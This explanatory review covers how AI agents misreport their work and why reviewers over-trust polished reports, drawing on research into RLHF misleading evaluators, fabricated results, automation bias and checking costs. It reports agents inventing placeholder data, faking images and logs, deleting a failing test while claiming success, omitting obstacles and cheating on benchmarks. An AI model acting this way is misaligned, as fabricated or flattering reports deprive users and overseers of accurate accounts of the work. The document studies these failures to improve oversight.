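Agents often fabricate evidence to replace something that failed. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether research agents misrepresent their results under pressure to finish, cites log analyses in which agents generated placeholder data after an experiment failed, then reported results as if the analysis had worked. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent that relied on instructions alone claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though checks verified none of them. The gap between claimed and verified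 success closed only when the researchers built verification into the system, so that the agent could not declare a task finished by itself.

Agents can also fabricate images. Staff at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, noticed agents taking such shortcuts on freelance jobs, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives the example of an agent that uses an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. A client may not notice unless they ask for the underlying 3D model. Agents can also falsify logs that they can write to, and they have edited the demonstration files that a tool called Showboat is supposed to fill with real output.

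### How training can produce this without intent

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score comes from a person's approval, training strengthens whatever gains approval. That usually includes good work, but it also includes work that only looks good if the person scoring it can't tell the difference.

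An early example involved a robot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks for which it is hard to write a scoring rule, such as a backflip. They showed a person two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Raters took three to five seconds on average. A program called a reward predictor learned from these choices to give each clip a score, and the agent trained to make its predicted score as high as possible. The predictor assumed that

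chance that the rater prefers clip A = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the scores of the two clips. If raters nearly always prefer A, the predictor has to score it well above B. If they cannot tell the clips apart, they choose each about half the time, and the formula fits only if a and b are equal.

OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters watching from that angle couldn't tell a real grasp from a fake one, so both earned the same score, and the fake was presumably easier to learn. Training had moved the robot towards clips that people liked, though it had no concept of a rater or of lying.

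Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but a deceptive camera angle misleads every rater in the same direction, so more comparisons only reinforce the robot's wrong behavior. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

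Seven years later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does something similar to language models. They compared models before and after this training on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. For questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. For programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Each model answered 250 questions per task, and the evaluators did not know which version they were judging.

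| Task and what the training rewarded | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, predicted verdict of a careful evaluator | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, predicted preference of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

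Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. On the questions, evaluators accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers after training, more than the half they would have accepted by choosing between the two options at random.

The evaluators' errors did not come from less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Both models invented evidence, but the untrained model often did so clumsily enough that readers noticed, while readers believed what the trained model invented. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and still passed the three to five tests that an evaluator typically wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became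 more accurate and misled people far less often, which points to the imperfect reward as the cause.

The models in this study were small and are now old, and the evaluators had limited time. Developers have since come to rely more on automatic checks, such as tests that a program must pass. These checks remove the human rater from that part of training, but a model's work can still pass them without being right. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited loopholes from 0.6% to 13.9%. They also cite an experiment in which about 1% cheating in earlier training data led to severe cheating once reinforcement learning began. In SpecBench itself, more capable models left smaller gaps between visible and held-out tests, though even the strongest models left some gap. So greater ability seems to help, at least on tasks the model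 can do honestly.

Training explains how a system could misreport without meaning to, but it doesn't show that every agent is unaware of doing it. In one session that Zhang reports, an agent told the user, with a tick, that it had converted the integration tests, when it had deleted one that it could not get to pass. Its reasoning had mentioned the deletion shortly before. This does not settle what the agent intended because, as *Beyond fabrication* points out, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process behind its answer. The user needed to know about the deleted test whatever the agent intended, and comparing the list of tests before and after the run would have revealed it.

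### How often agents misreport their work

Transluce's study counted cases of "overselling" in about 8,600 real coding sessions. An agent oversells when a user who read only its messages would think the work more complete or better tested than the record supports. The sessions came from Transluce's own work and from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. Claude Opus 5 judged each session by a written set of rules.

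In SWE-chat, 34.7% of 4,788 sessions contained some overselling and 1.8%, or about 86 sessions, contained a severe case. A case was severe if it was blatant, such as an invented test result, or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A second model produced arguments against every severe verdict and could overturn it, to reduce false alarms. In Transluce's own 3,627 sessions, 5.7% contained some overselling and 0.1% a severe case. The study's headline figure of around 2% therefore applies to the public SWE-chat sessions, and the severe rate across both sources is about 1.1%.

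The 34.7% rate is close to the 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found in agents' reports. The two studies don't confirm each other independently, since both sampled sessions from public repositories. Transluce's rules count a false claim even if the agent corrected it a few messages later, which pushes the figure up. On the other hand, the judge had trouble catching agents that misled by omission, because that requires checking the whole session. Almost four in five of the SWE-chat sessions came from a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the result is weak evidence about newer models.

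Nobody knows exactly why the public rate is six times Transluce's own, but the type of work probably matters. Ryan Greenblatt, whose Redwood Research post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* inspired Transluce's categories, warns that he often gives agents very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and says this makes such behaviour more common and more visible. Reviewers who rely on artefacts because they cannot easily check the work are in much the same position.

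The figures for research agents are higher, but they count different things. *Beyond fabrication* cites a benchmark, MLR-Bench, that found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. "Invalidated" includes experiments that ran but did not support their conclusions. *RIDAR* (2026), a system that scans agents' research for integrity breaches, found an average of 17.6 problems per run when agents carried out a whole research project. Across three kinds of task, manipulated reporting and inflated claims about the work's contribution made up 57.6% of the problems it found. That percentage is a share of problems, so it does not show what proportion of runs were misleading.

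Some research agents have behaved much better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the underlying records of agents' work on two open-ended projects. The agents started with attractive claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of the eleven people asked had expected the agent to cherry-pick. The researchers found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result. The agent in charge, which had been told to double-check the helpers, caught all five before the final draft. Two projects are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that having another agent check the work can stop some false reports before they reach a person.

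Developers also publish their own tests in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks when it is released. According to the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's card reports that these two models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The comparison gives no rate, so a reviewer cannot tell how many reports leave something out, but it does show that a newer model can be worse at this than its predecessor. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, as quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes a subtler fault, in which the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing research while working with teams of biologists.

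IT Brew reports that on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, the "cheat probability" was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 75% or more for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models. These figures cover shortcuts in general, such as finding a hidden answer key, and an agent that takes a shortcut may still describe it honestly. Still, the same screenshot or test report deserves more doubt when it comes from a model that often cheats.

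## Why polished reports, pictures and video persuade

An agent's record of cheating is a good reason to doubt its screenshots, but reviewers also respond to how the screenshots are presented. The shop's agent could report on the faulty cancel button in two ways. One report is a text file with the test output and a screenshot of a cancelled order. The other has the same output and screenshot, plus headings, coloured ticks, captions and a confident summary. Neither covers shipped orders, so the developer has no reason to trust one more than the other, but many people would probably prefer the second.

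The two reports differ only in polish. Polish here means features of presentation, such as layout, fluency and images, that can change without changing what a report shows to be true.

### Polish and clarity

Some changes in presentation add clarity by helping a reviewer find faults. If the report opened with "Shipped orders: not tested", the developer would know within seconds what to check. The white lines in Christiano and colleagues' robot scene helped their raters in the same way.

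Polish makes reviewers more likely to accept both correct and faulty work, while clarity helps them accept more of the correct work and less of the faulty work. The figures in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| Report | Correct work accepted | Faulty work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 50% |
| More polished | 90% | 65% |
| Clearer | 90% | 30% |

A questionnaire about how much reviewers trust a report can't separate the effects of polish and clarity, because people may like a polished report as much as a clear one. To separate them, researchers have to show people both correct and faulty work and count how much of each they accept. Much of the research on presentation measures only trust or preference.

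### The argument that polish has stopped meaning anything

People may trust polish because it used to be informative. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, make this argument about AI-written text. Applied to agents' reports, it has four premises:

1. A well-finished report used to take effort.
2. People who made that effort usually took care over the work too, so finish was a fair sign of care.
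3. Agents make finish nearly free, so careless work can look as good as careful work.
4. Readers still treat finish as a sign of care.

If all four are true, readers trust polished work more than it deserves.

Signalling theory holds that a signal is trustworthy only if it is hard to fake. Suppose a builder who did a job properly can write a neat report in an hour because he has the measurements and photographs, while a builder who skimped needs six hours because he has to invent them. If being believed is worth three hours' work to each of them, only the careful builder will write the report. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. If an agent can write either report in a minute, both builders will send one and the client will learn nothing from it, which is called a pooling equilibrium.

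Clients who trust neat reports as much as they used to can overestimate the chance that a job was done right. Suppose that 70% of jobs are right, and that neat reports used to come with 80% of the right jobs and 20% of the faulty ones. A neat report then had an evidential weight of 4 (80% divided by 20%) and raised the chance that the job was right from 70% to about 90%. If agents now produce neat reports for 98% of right jobs and 95% of faulty ones, the weight is about 1.03 and the chance is about 71%, but a client who reads the report in the old way will still believe it is 90%.

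Good prose certainly used to take education and editing, but other kinds of polish were easy to produce long before AI agents. Testing tools have printed neat summaries for decades, whether or not the tests were any good.

The evidence that polish reflects care is weaker. Zhang and colleagues base the link on theory and don't measure how closely polish used to track accuracy. Among programmers, at least, accurate answers don't seem to have needed polish. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The human answers were more casual, with phrases such as "btw" and "I guess", but programmers rated them as more correct (4.41 against 3.21 on average). The study compared people with a model, so it doesn't show whether neat human answers were better than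 scruffy ones.

Language models have clearly made fluent text easy to produce. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites studies in which they improved grammar and fluency but may have reduced depth or originality. Kabir and colleagues found wrong information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions, though the answers were generally formal and confident. The study used GPT-3.5, an old model, but its age doesn't matter as long as wrong answers still look like right ones. Video is a partial exception because, although software can add zooms and captions to any recording for free, an agent can film a refusal message only if a page displays one.

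The evidence that readers still trust fluent writing is mixed. Zhang and colleagues asked 81 people to judge fluent summaries, some true and some fabricated. Without any added signal, people gave the fabrications an average of 6.28 and the true summaries 5.78, a difference well within chance (p = .43). Zhang and colleagues take this as confirming that fluency misleads people, but people who ignored fluency and guessed would have produced the same result. The study would have had to compare fluent summaries with clumsy ones to show that fluency was responsible.

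Some readers may be learning to distrust polish. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, readers found headlines less accurate when they carried an AI label, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. The programmers in Kabir's study identified ChatGPT's answer about 81% of the time, partly by its formal language and tidy structure. If reviewers start to treat a neat layout as a sign of machine writing, they may reject sound work because of its appearance.

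### Photographs that prove nothing

Experiments that vary the picture but keep the claim the same give better evidence. Newman and colleagues (2012) showed people trivia claims, such as that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches. Some claims came with a photograph of their subject, such as macadamia nuts, that didn't help people decide whether the claim was true. People judged the claims with photographs true more often. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes the experiment and reports that researchers have replicated the effect several times.

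One likely explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that readers often treat ease as a sign of truth, and a photograph may make a claim easier to picture. A screenshot of the shop's order page beside the sentence "customers cannot cancel shipped orders" could have the same effect, since it shows what the claim is about but not whether it is true. But the developer can judge the claim better than Newman's participants could judge theirs, because she knows the software and can try the button.

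Brain images were once a popular example of the same effect, but the finding has not held up. In three experiments by McCabe and Castel (2008), as summarised in *Empirical neuroenchantment*, people saw more scientific merit in research on the mind when it came with a colourful brain scan than with a bar graph or plain text. Michael and colleagues (2013) repeated the work on a large scale and found little or no effect. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports that two reviews and several other studies also failed to reproduce the finding.

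The failure doesn't refute the trivia experiments, which tested a different question. Newman's participants had only a one-line claim to go on, whereas McCabe and Castel's readers had a description of the research, so the picture may have had less effect. If that explains the difference, a screenshot would matter most to a reviewer who reads only the summary line of a report.

The evidence that irrelevant wording persuades people is stronger than the evidence that brain scans do. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* describes an experiment by Weisberg and colleagues in which people without training in neuroscience read good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena. Some of the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience, which made the bad ones more satisfying but made no difference to the good ones. The result was the same with students of cognitive neuroscience. An agent's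 report can contain a lot of accurate technical detail that has nothing to do with whether the feature works, and this experiment suggests that such detail would help weak reports most.

The reader's hopes probably matter too. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) describes two experiments in which people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They judged the study sound when its result agreed with their existing beliefs and criticised the same study when it did not. A developer who wants to merge a change before the weekend may likewise be less critical of a report that the change works.

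### Camera angle, speed and captions

Viewers tend to assume that what they see in a photograph really happened, even if someone posed or altered it. *Hunters and Gatherers of Pictures* suggests this may be because viewers know a device took the picture and assume the photographer's intentions had little influence on it. That assumption is only partly right for an agent's screenshot, because the agent chose what to show and how to caption it.

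A genuine picture with a false description can mislead as well as a doctored one, and seems to be more common. *Beyond (Mis)Representation* examined a sample of false or misleading content about COVID-19 and found that 35% of it described an unedited image or video as something it was not, while only about 10% contained manipulated visuals. A reviewer who checks an agent's screenshot only for signs of editing would miss a false description of it.

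The choice of camera can also change what people conclude from accurate footage. In *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent*, viewers judged an officer's actions less intentional when they saw an incident through the officer's body camera than through a dashboard camera, partly because the body camera showed less of the officer. Neither recording would have looked misleading by itself.

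Studies of slow-motion video have produced conflicting results. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees chose more severe punishments for high-impact tackles when they watched in slow motion. It cites earlier work by Caruso and colleagues in which slow motion made a violent act look more deliberate. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* found no significant difference in how elite officials judged intent in slow motion and at normal speed. Training may have protected these officials from the effect, and the researchers leave open whether ordinary viewers would be influenced.

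Devin's recordings slow down around the agent's labels. These studies don't show that slow motion makes software look as if it works, because judging whether a player meant to hurt someone is a different task. A simpler worry is that editing can hide delays. Warp cuts the stretches in which the agent was waiting on the network, so a cancel button that takes 20 seconds to respond could look instant.

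Captions may matter more than speed. *Carry-over effects of priming viewers with pro and anti-establishment messages* used a re-enactment video from the criminal case against a man named Zadorov. Viewers heard a narration that favoured the prosecution, one that favoured the defence, or none. Before and after watching, they rated their agreement that he was guilty from 1 to 7.

| Narration | Average before | Average after |
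|---|---|---|
| For the prosecution | 3.55 | 4.61 |
| None | 3.19 | 3.70 |
| For the defence | 3.38 | 3.09 (change not significant) |

Roughly 60 people watched each version. Even without narration, the video moved viewers towards thinking the defendant was guilty, and the version with the prosecution's narration moved them about twice as far. An agent that labels a moment in its own recording "Feature confirmed working" is also narrating for one side. The comparison isn't exact, because an unclear criminal case leaves more room for interpretation than whether a button works.

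### Fluent answers and citations

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people overseeing AI take mistaken shortcuts, such as treating fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. The two studies they cite for this both support a more modest claim.

Kabir and colleagues gave 12 programmers pairs of answers to the same question, one from ChatGPT and one from Stack Overflow. The programmers failed to spot incorrect answers 39% of the time. Asked why, seven said that ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and easy-to-read explanations had convinced them. People can be wrong about their own reasons, though, and the researchers did not test the same wrong answers in a clumsier style. The programmers also preferred the Stack Overflow answers 65% of the time, so fluent writing did not usually win them over. They mostly missed errors in answers that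 were hard to verify, such as those that had to be run in a programming environment or compared with long documentation.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one or five. The citations were either relevant web pages or random links taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did.

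Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that this held even for random citations, but their detailed results are less clear. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When they had looked at the random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). They checked citations in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, and a check meant hovering the mouse over a number to see the web address. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were right, so it can't show that citations lead people to accept errors.

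Larger datasets give conflicting evidence on whether people prefer answers with more citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people comparing two answers by chatbots that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

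By contrast, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers comparing answers to scientific questions preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources. The data included 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, people with PhD-level training marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list. These judges knew their fields and could open the sources, which may explain why the number of references alone did not impress them. A developer reviewing code in a language she knows well is probably more like them than like the general public.

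### Output that looks finished

The most widely reported evidence about polish comes from Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, which compared 1,209 conversations in which the company's Claude models produced an "artifact" with 8,621 in which they did not. "Artifact" is Anthropic's term for things such as code, documents and interactive tools, which are usually the work itself and not evidence about the work. Users in the artifact conversations were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1), although according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index* they gave more precise instructions at the start.

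Anthropic compared conversations with and without artifacts, not more and less polished output. Its comparison therefore doesn't establish that people question output less when it is more polished, as both The Decoder and Axios' *Finish Line* (2026) reported. People who ask for a working tool may have fewer facts to check than people who ask a question. They may also test the tool outside the conversation, as Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* acknowledges, and a conversation log would not show it. Polish is still one possible explanation, and Anthropic presents it that way.

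Smaller studies offer some support for this. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of people new to making charts, eight participants seemed to trust ChatGPT's charts because they looked clear, even when the charts had design flaws the participants did not recognise. One called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", though that person's charts averaged 2.4 flaws. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for reviewing research literature said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. People who expected the tool to save them more time were somewhat more willing to do so. The study did not observe whether they would actually skip the check.

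Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the problem could grow if agents are trained on users' approvals, because tired users approve whatever reads well and the training would favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. They have not measured this in a deployed agent, though Wen and colleagues' results make it plausible.

### The missing experiment on agents

No published experiment seems to have given reviewers the same faulty run with a plain report and with a polished one, or to have compared video, screenshots and text as evidence of a single run. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that few user studies have compared forms of supporting information for judging whether an AI answer is true. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of agents' runs, but with different tasks for each summary.

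Three conclusions about agents are therefore extrapolations:

- Screenshots make reviewers readier to accept a false claim. This rests on trivia statements that people had little means of checking.
- An agent's captions steer how reviewers read its video. This rests on narration in a criminal case.
- References to log lines earn trust that nobody then verifies. This rests on web links in chatbot answers.

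There is even less basis for saying that video persuades reviewers more than screenshots do. It is plausible, but video also shows the steps between screens, which could expose a fault not visible in a still image.

Expertise might weaken all these effects in professional reviewers, as it may have done for the football officials. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between knowing a topic and overlooking wrong answers, but twelve people are too few to settle the question. Researchers could settle much of it by writing a plain and a polished report of each of several correct and faulty runs, with the same evidence in both versions, and counting which reports professional developers accept. They would also need to record how long each review took, since faster review is the main expected benefit of good presentation.

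### When good formatting helps

One argument for formatted reports is that reviewers need them. Raw traces are tedious, as Magentic-UI's users complained, and a reviewer who gives up on a log won't find its faults. A report that groups results by requirement could let reviewers spend their time on the doubtful results.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a controlled experiment on chatbot answers, found that clickable sources led people to rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on correct answers and, unless they contradicted themselves, on wrong ones too. Both additions make an answer look better supported, but a reader can check the claim against a source, whereas the explanation comes from the same model as the answer.

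Showing the evidence for an AI's claims doesn't always change how much people rely on them. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched each claim in an AI's answer about research papers with its evidence. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less when they used the display, but they relied on the model's answers about as much as before. The researchers suggest that the transparent design may itself have seemed trustworthy, offsetting people's doubts about the model.

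Zhang and colleagues designed an indicator of how much verified evidence stands behind a text. In their user study, they set it high for true summaries and to zero for fabricated ones, so it was always right. People rated the true summaries 4.15 points above the fabrications, a very large effect. But when the researchers computed the score automatically for 200 AI answers, it had only about a 54% chance of ranking a sound answer above a hallucinated one, compared with 50% for random guessing. A reader could not tell the accurate indicator from the nearly useless one by looking at it. Green ticks in an agent's report have the same weakness, so a team that relies on them needs to know how often they appear on faulty work.

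## Trust, over-reliance and automation bias

Reviewers can act on an agent's output in ways that don't match what they think of it. A team could know exactly how often green ticks appear on faulty work, and its developers might still merge any work that has them. Psychologists were studying this difference between opinion and action with simulated flights in the 1990s.

### Attitudes, acts and two kinds of error

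Trust is the degree to which a person expects a system to be right, and reliance is acting on that system, such as by accepting its output or following its advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting what people accept. The two don't always change together. For example, the PaperTrail display lowered trust but hardly changed reliance. A developer may also trust an agent and still check its work because a mistake would have serious consequences.

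Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call reliance appropriate when a person accepts a correct AI output or corrects a wrong one. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

Complacency and automation bias can both lead to over-reliance. Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than it needs because it seems to be working. Automation bias means letting the system's output replace one's own search for information. A developer who never looks at the log of an hour-long run is complacent. If she then relies only on the agent's report to decide whether the button works, she shows automation bias.

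In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka distinguishes two errors that people make with automated aids. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not point it out. They make a commission error when they follow the aid without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it.

The shop's developer made both kinds of error. She made a commission error when she merged the change, relying on a statement that customers could cancel an order until it shipped. She also failed to notice that the agent had never tested a shipped order, because nothing in the package mentioned it, and this was an omission error. Omission errors are probably harder to discover afterwards, since there is no false statement to go back to.

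Researchers have to count reliance on correct and faulty outputs separately, because a single accuracy score can hide a reviewer's failure to catch faults. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs and 90 are right. A reviewer who accepts everything gives the right verdict 90 times but catches none of the ten faulty runs. A second reviewer, who accepts 80 of the good runs and two of the faulty ones, gives the right verdict 88 times but catches eight faulty runs.

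### The simulated flights

In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenter told them the aid could miss events or give bad advice, but that the gauges and map were always right.

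The flights contained 100 events. The aid did not announce six of them, and for another six it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or map. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, and 23% followed all six.

Skitka reports scores for all 100 events and for the 88 on which the aid was right. Subtracting the second from the first gives the scores for the remaining 12.

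| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved performance overall, but it was wrong on 12 of the 100 events. People without it handled almost all of those 12 correctly, while people with it handled fewer than half. The total score for people with the aid was 88.7, close to the aid's own score of 88.

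These participants underestimated the aid. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events and gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, but the true figure was 94% for both. They still relied on it when it was wrong, so a developer who says she is sceptical of AI agents may accept as much faulty work as anyone else.

Skitka's second experiment tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. The partner helped to watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Some participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. In training, some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some were also taught about omission and commission errors.

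Neither the partner nor the prompt made a significant difference. Explaining the errors helped a little, with people making 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training and 3.31 among those told only that they must verify. None of the remedies reduced omission errors. A banner asking developers to review AI-generated changes carefully is much like the "Verify" prompt, so a team shouldn't expect much from it.

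Professionals make these errors too, not only students flying for course credit, who may be careless. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of computerised aircraft simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A reviewer could likewise sincerely but wrongly say that she saw the agent test a shipped order. A record of which files and screens she opened would be better evidence than her memory.

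Parasuraman and Manzey's review of such experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This is a reason to doubt that a senior developer will review agents' work well just because she has done it often. Skitka's training did have a modest benefit, but it described specific errors to people instead of giving them more time with the aid.

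### Deference and lapses of attention

One explanation is that people defer to automation out of habit, or don't notice that anything needs checking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, connect this with dual-process theory, which holds that people mostly use fast, intuitive thinking because it takes less effort than slow, analytical thinking. On this account, a reviewer forms a general impression of how good an agent is and applies it to each new report without analysing its contents.

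*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A developer who writes code while an agent works has to divide their attention in this way, and supervising several agents divides it further.

Skitka also asked whether people who make commission errors look at the contradicting evidence and dismiss it, or never look. She had 70 students imagine flying a plane and hearing a bang. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing, and the students had to decide which engine to turn off. Each student made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges, and with the airport nearer or farther away.

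On average, people showed no preference for the computer over the gauges beyond what its reliability justified. They went with the more reliable source, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. A similar study with 69 students and a car's warning system also found no average preference. Skitka concludes that people in the flight experiments probably never checked the gauges, since people weigh both sources sensibly when both are in front of them.

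That inference is indirect. The imaginary pilots had no joystick to handle, and the experimenter told them exactly how reliable each source was. Some individuals leaned consistently towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but these differences disappear in the average. And even if people never looked, we still wouldn't know whether they forgot to or decided that it wasn't worth the trouble.

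### When a check is worth its cost

The other explanation is that people economise. Checking takes time and effort, and most checks find nothing wrong. Whether a reviewer should make a particular check depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the work is wrong
- q, the chance that the check catches the error if there is one
- L, the loss if the error gets through
- c, the cost of making the check

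If she skips the check, her average loss is p × L. If she makes it, she pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the check misses an error, so her average cost is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Checking is cheaper on average when

p × q × L > c

Suppose the agent is wrong one time in ten, a check would catch half of its errors, and each missed error wastes an hour. The check then prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes per run. If it takes five minutes, a reviewer who wants to save time will skip it. She will accept some faulty work, but her decision is reasonable if these four numbers are right. The check would save time overall if the agent were wrong more than one time in six.

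Which check a reviewer chooses matters as much as their willingness to check. The table compares three checks on the cancel button, using invented figures for each and the same error rate and one-hour loss as before.

| Check | Cost | Errors it catches | Average saving | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the 40-second video again | 0.7 minutes | 5% | 0.3 minutes | No |
| Read all the changed code | 15 minutes | 80% | 4.8 minutes | No |
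| Try the button on a shipped order | 2 minutes | 95% | 5.7 minutes | Yes |

Watching the video again is the cheapest check but also a waste of time, because nearly every faulty version would produce the same video.

The rule leaves out false alarms. If 90% of runs are correct, a check wrongly flags one in ten of those, and each false alarm takes 15 minutes to clear up, then false alarms add an average of 0.9 × 0.1 × 15 = 1.35 minutes per run. A reviewer should add that to c.

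A reviewer can also follow the rule but use a bad estimate of p. In the earlier example of the neat report, a client who reads it in the old way thinks the job has a 90% chance of being right, when the true figure is about 71%. He puts p at 0.1 and values the half-effective check at 3 minutes, so he skips it because it takes five. With the true p of 0.29, the check is worth 0.29 × 0.5 × 60, or 8.7 minutes, so he should have done it.

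The person who does the check often isn't the one who suffers the loss. Suppose the shop spends an hour dealing with a missed fault, with the developer taking ten minutes to repair the code and her colleagues taking fifty to handle refunds and apologies. If a check has a 5% chance of preventing this, it saves the shop three minutes on average, but only half a minute of that is the developer's. Neither figure includes the trouble to customers. She therefore has a reason to skip even a one-minute check. The shop can change that incentive by counting review as part of her work, so that it pays for her time, or by giving her more of the responsibility for faults.

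Giving people responsibility doesn't reliably change what they do. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some of their pilots, it made no significant difference to performance. Whatever their group, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. These last two findings are correlations, and careful people may be more inclined to feel responsible.

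### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefits, largely without being aware of it, and rely on the AI when engaging does not seem worthwhile. Explanations had generally failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier studies. The team suspected this was because reading the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to read them.

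Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw an explanation, which was the AI's route either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of directions such as "left, up, right".

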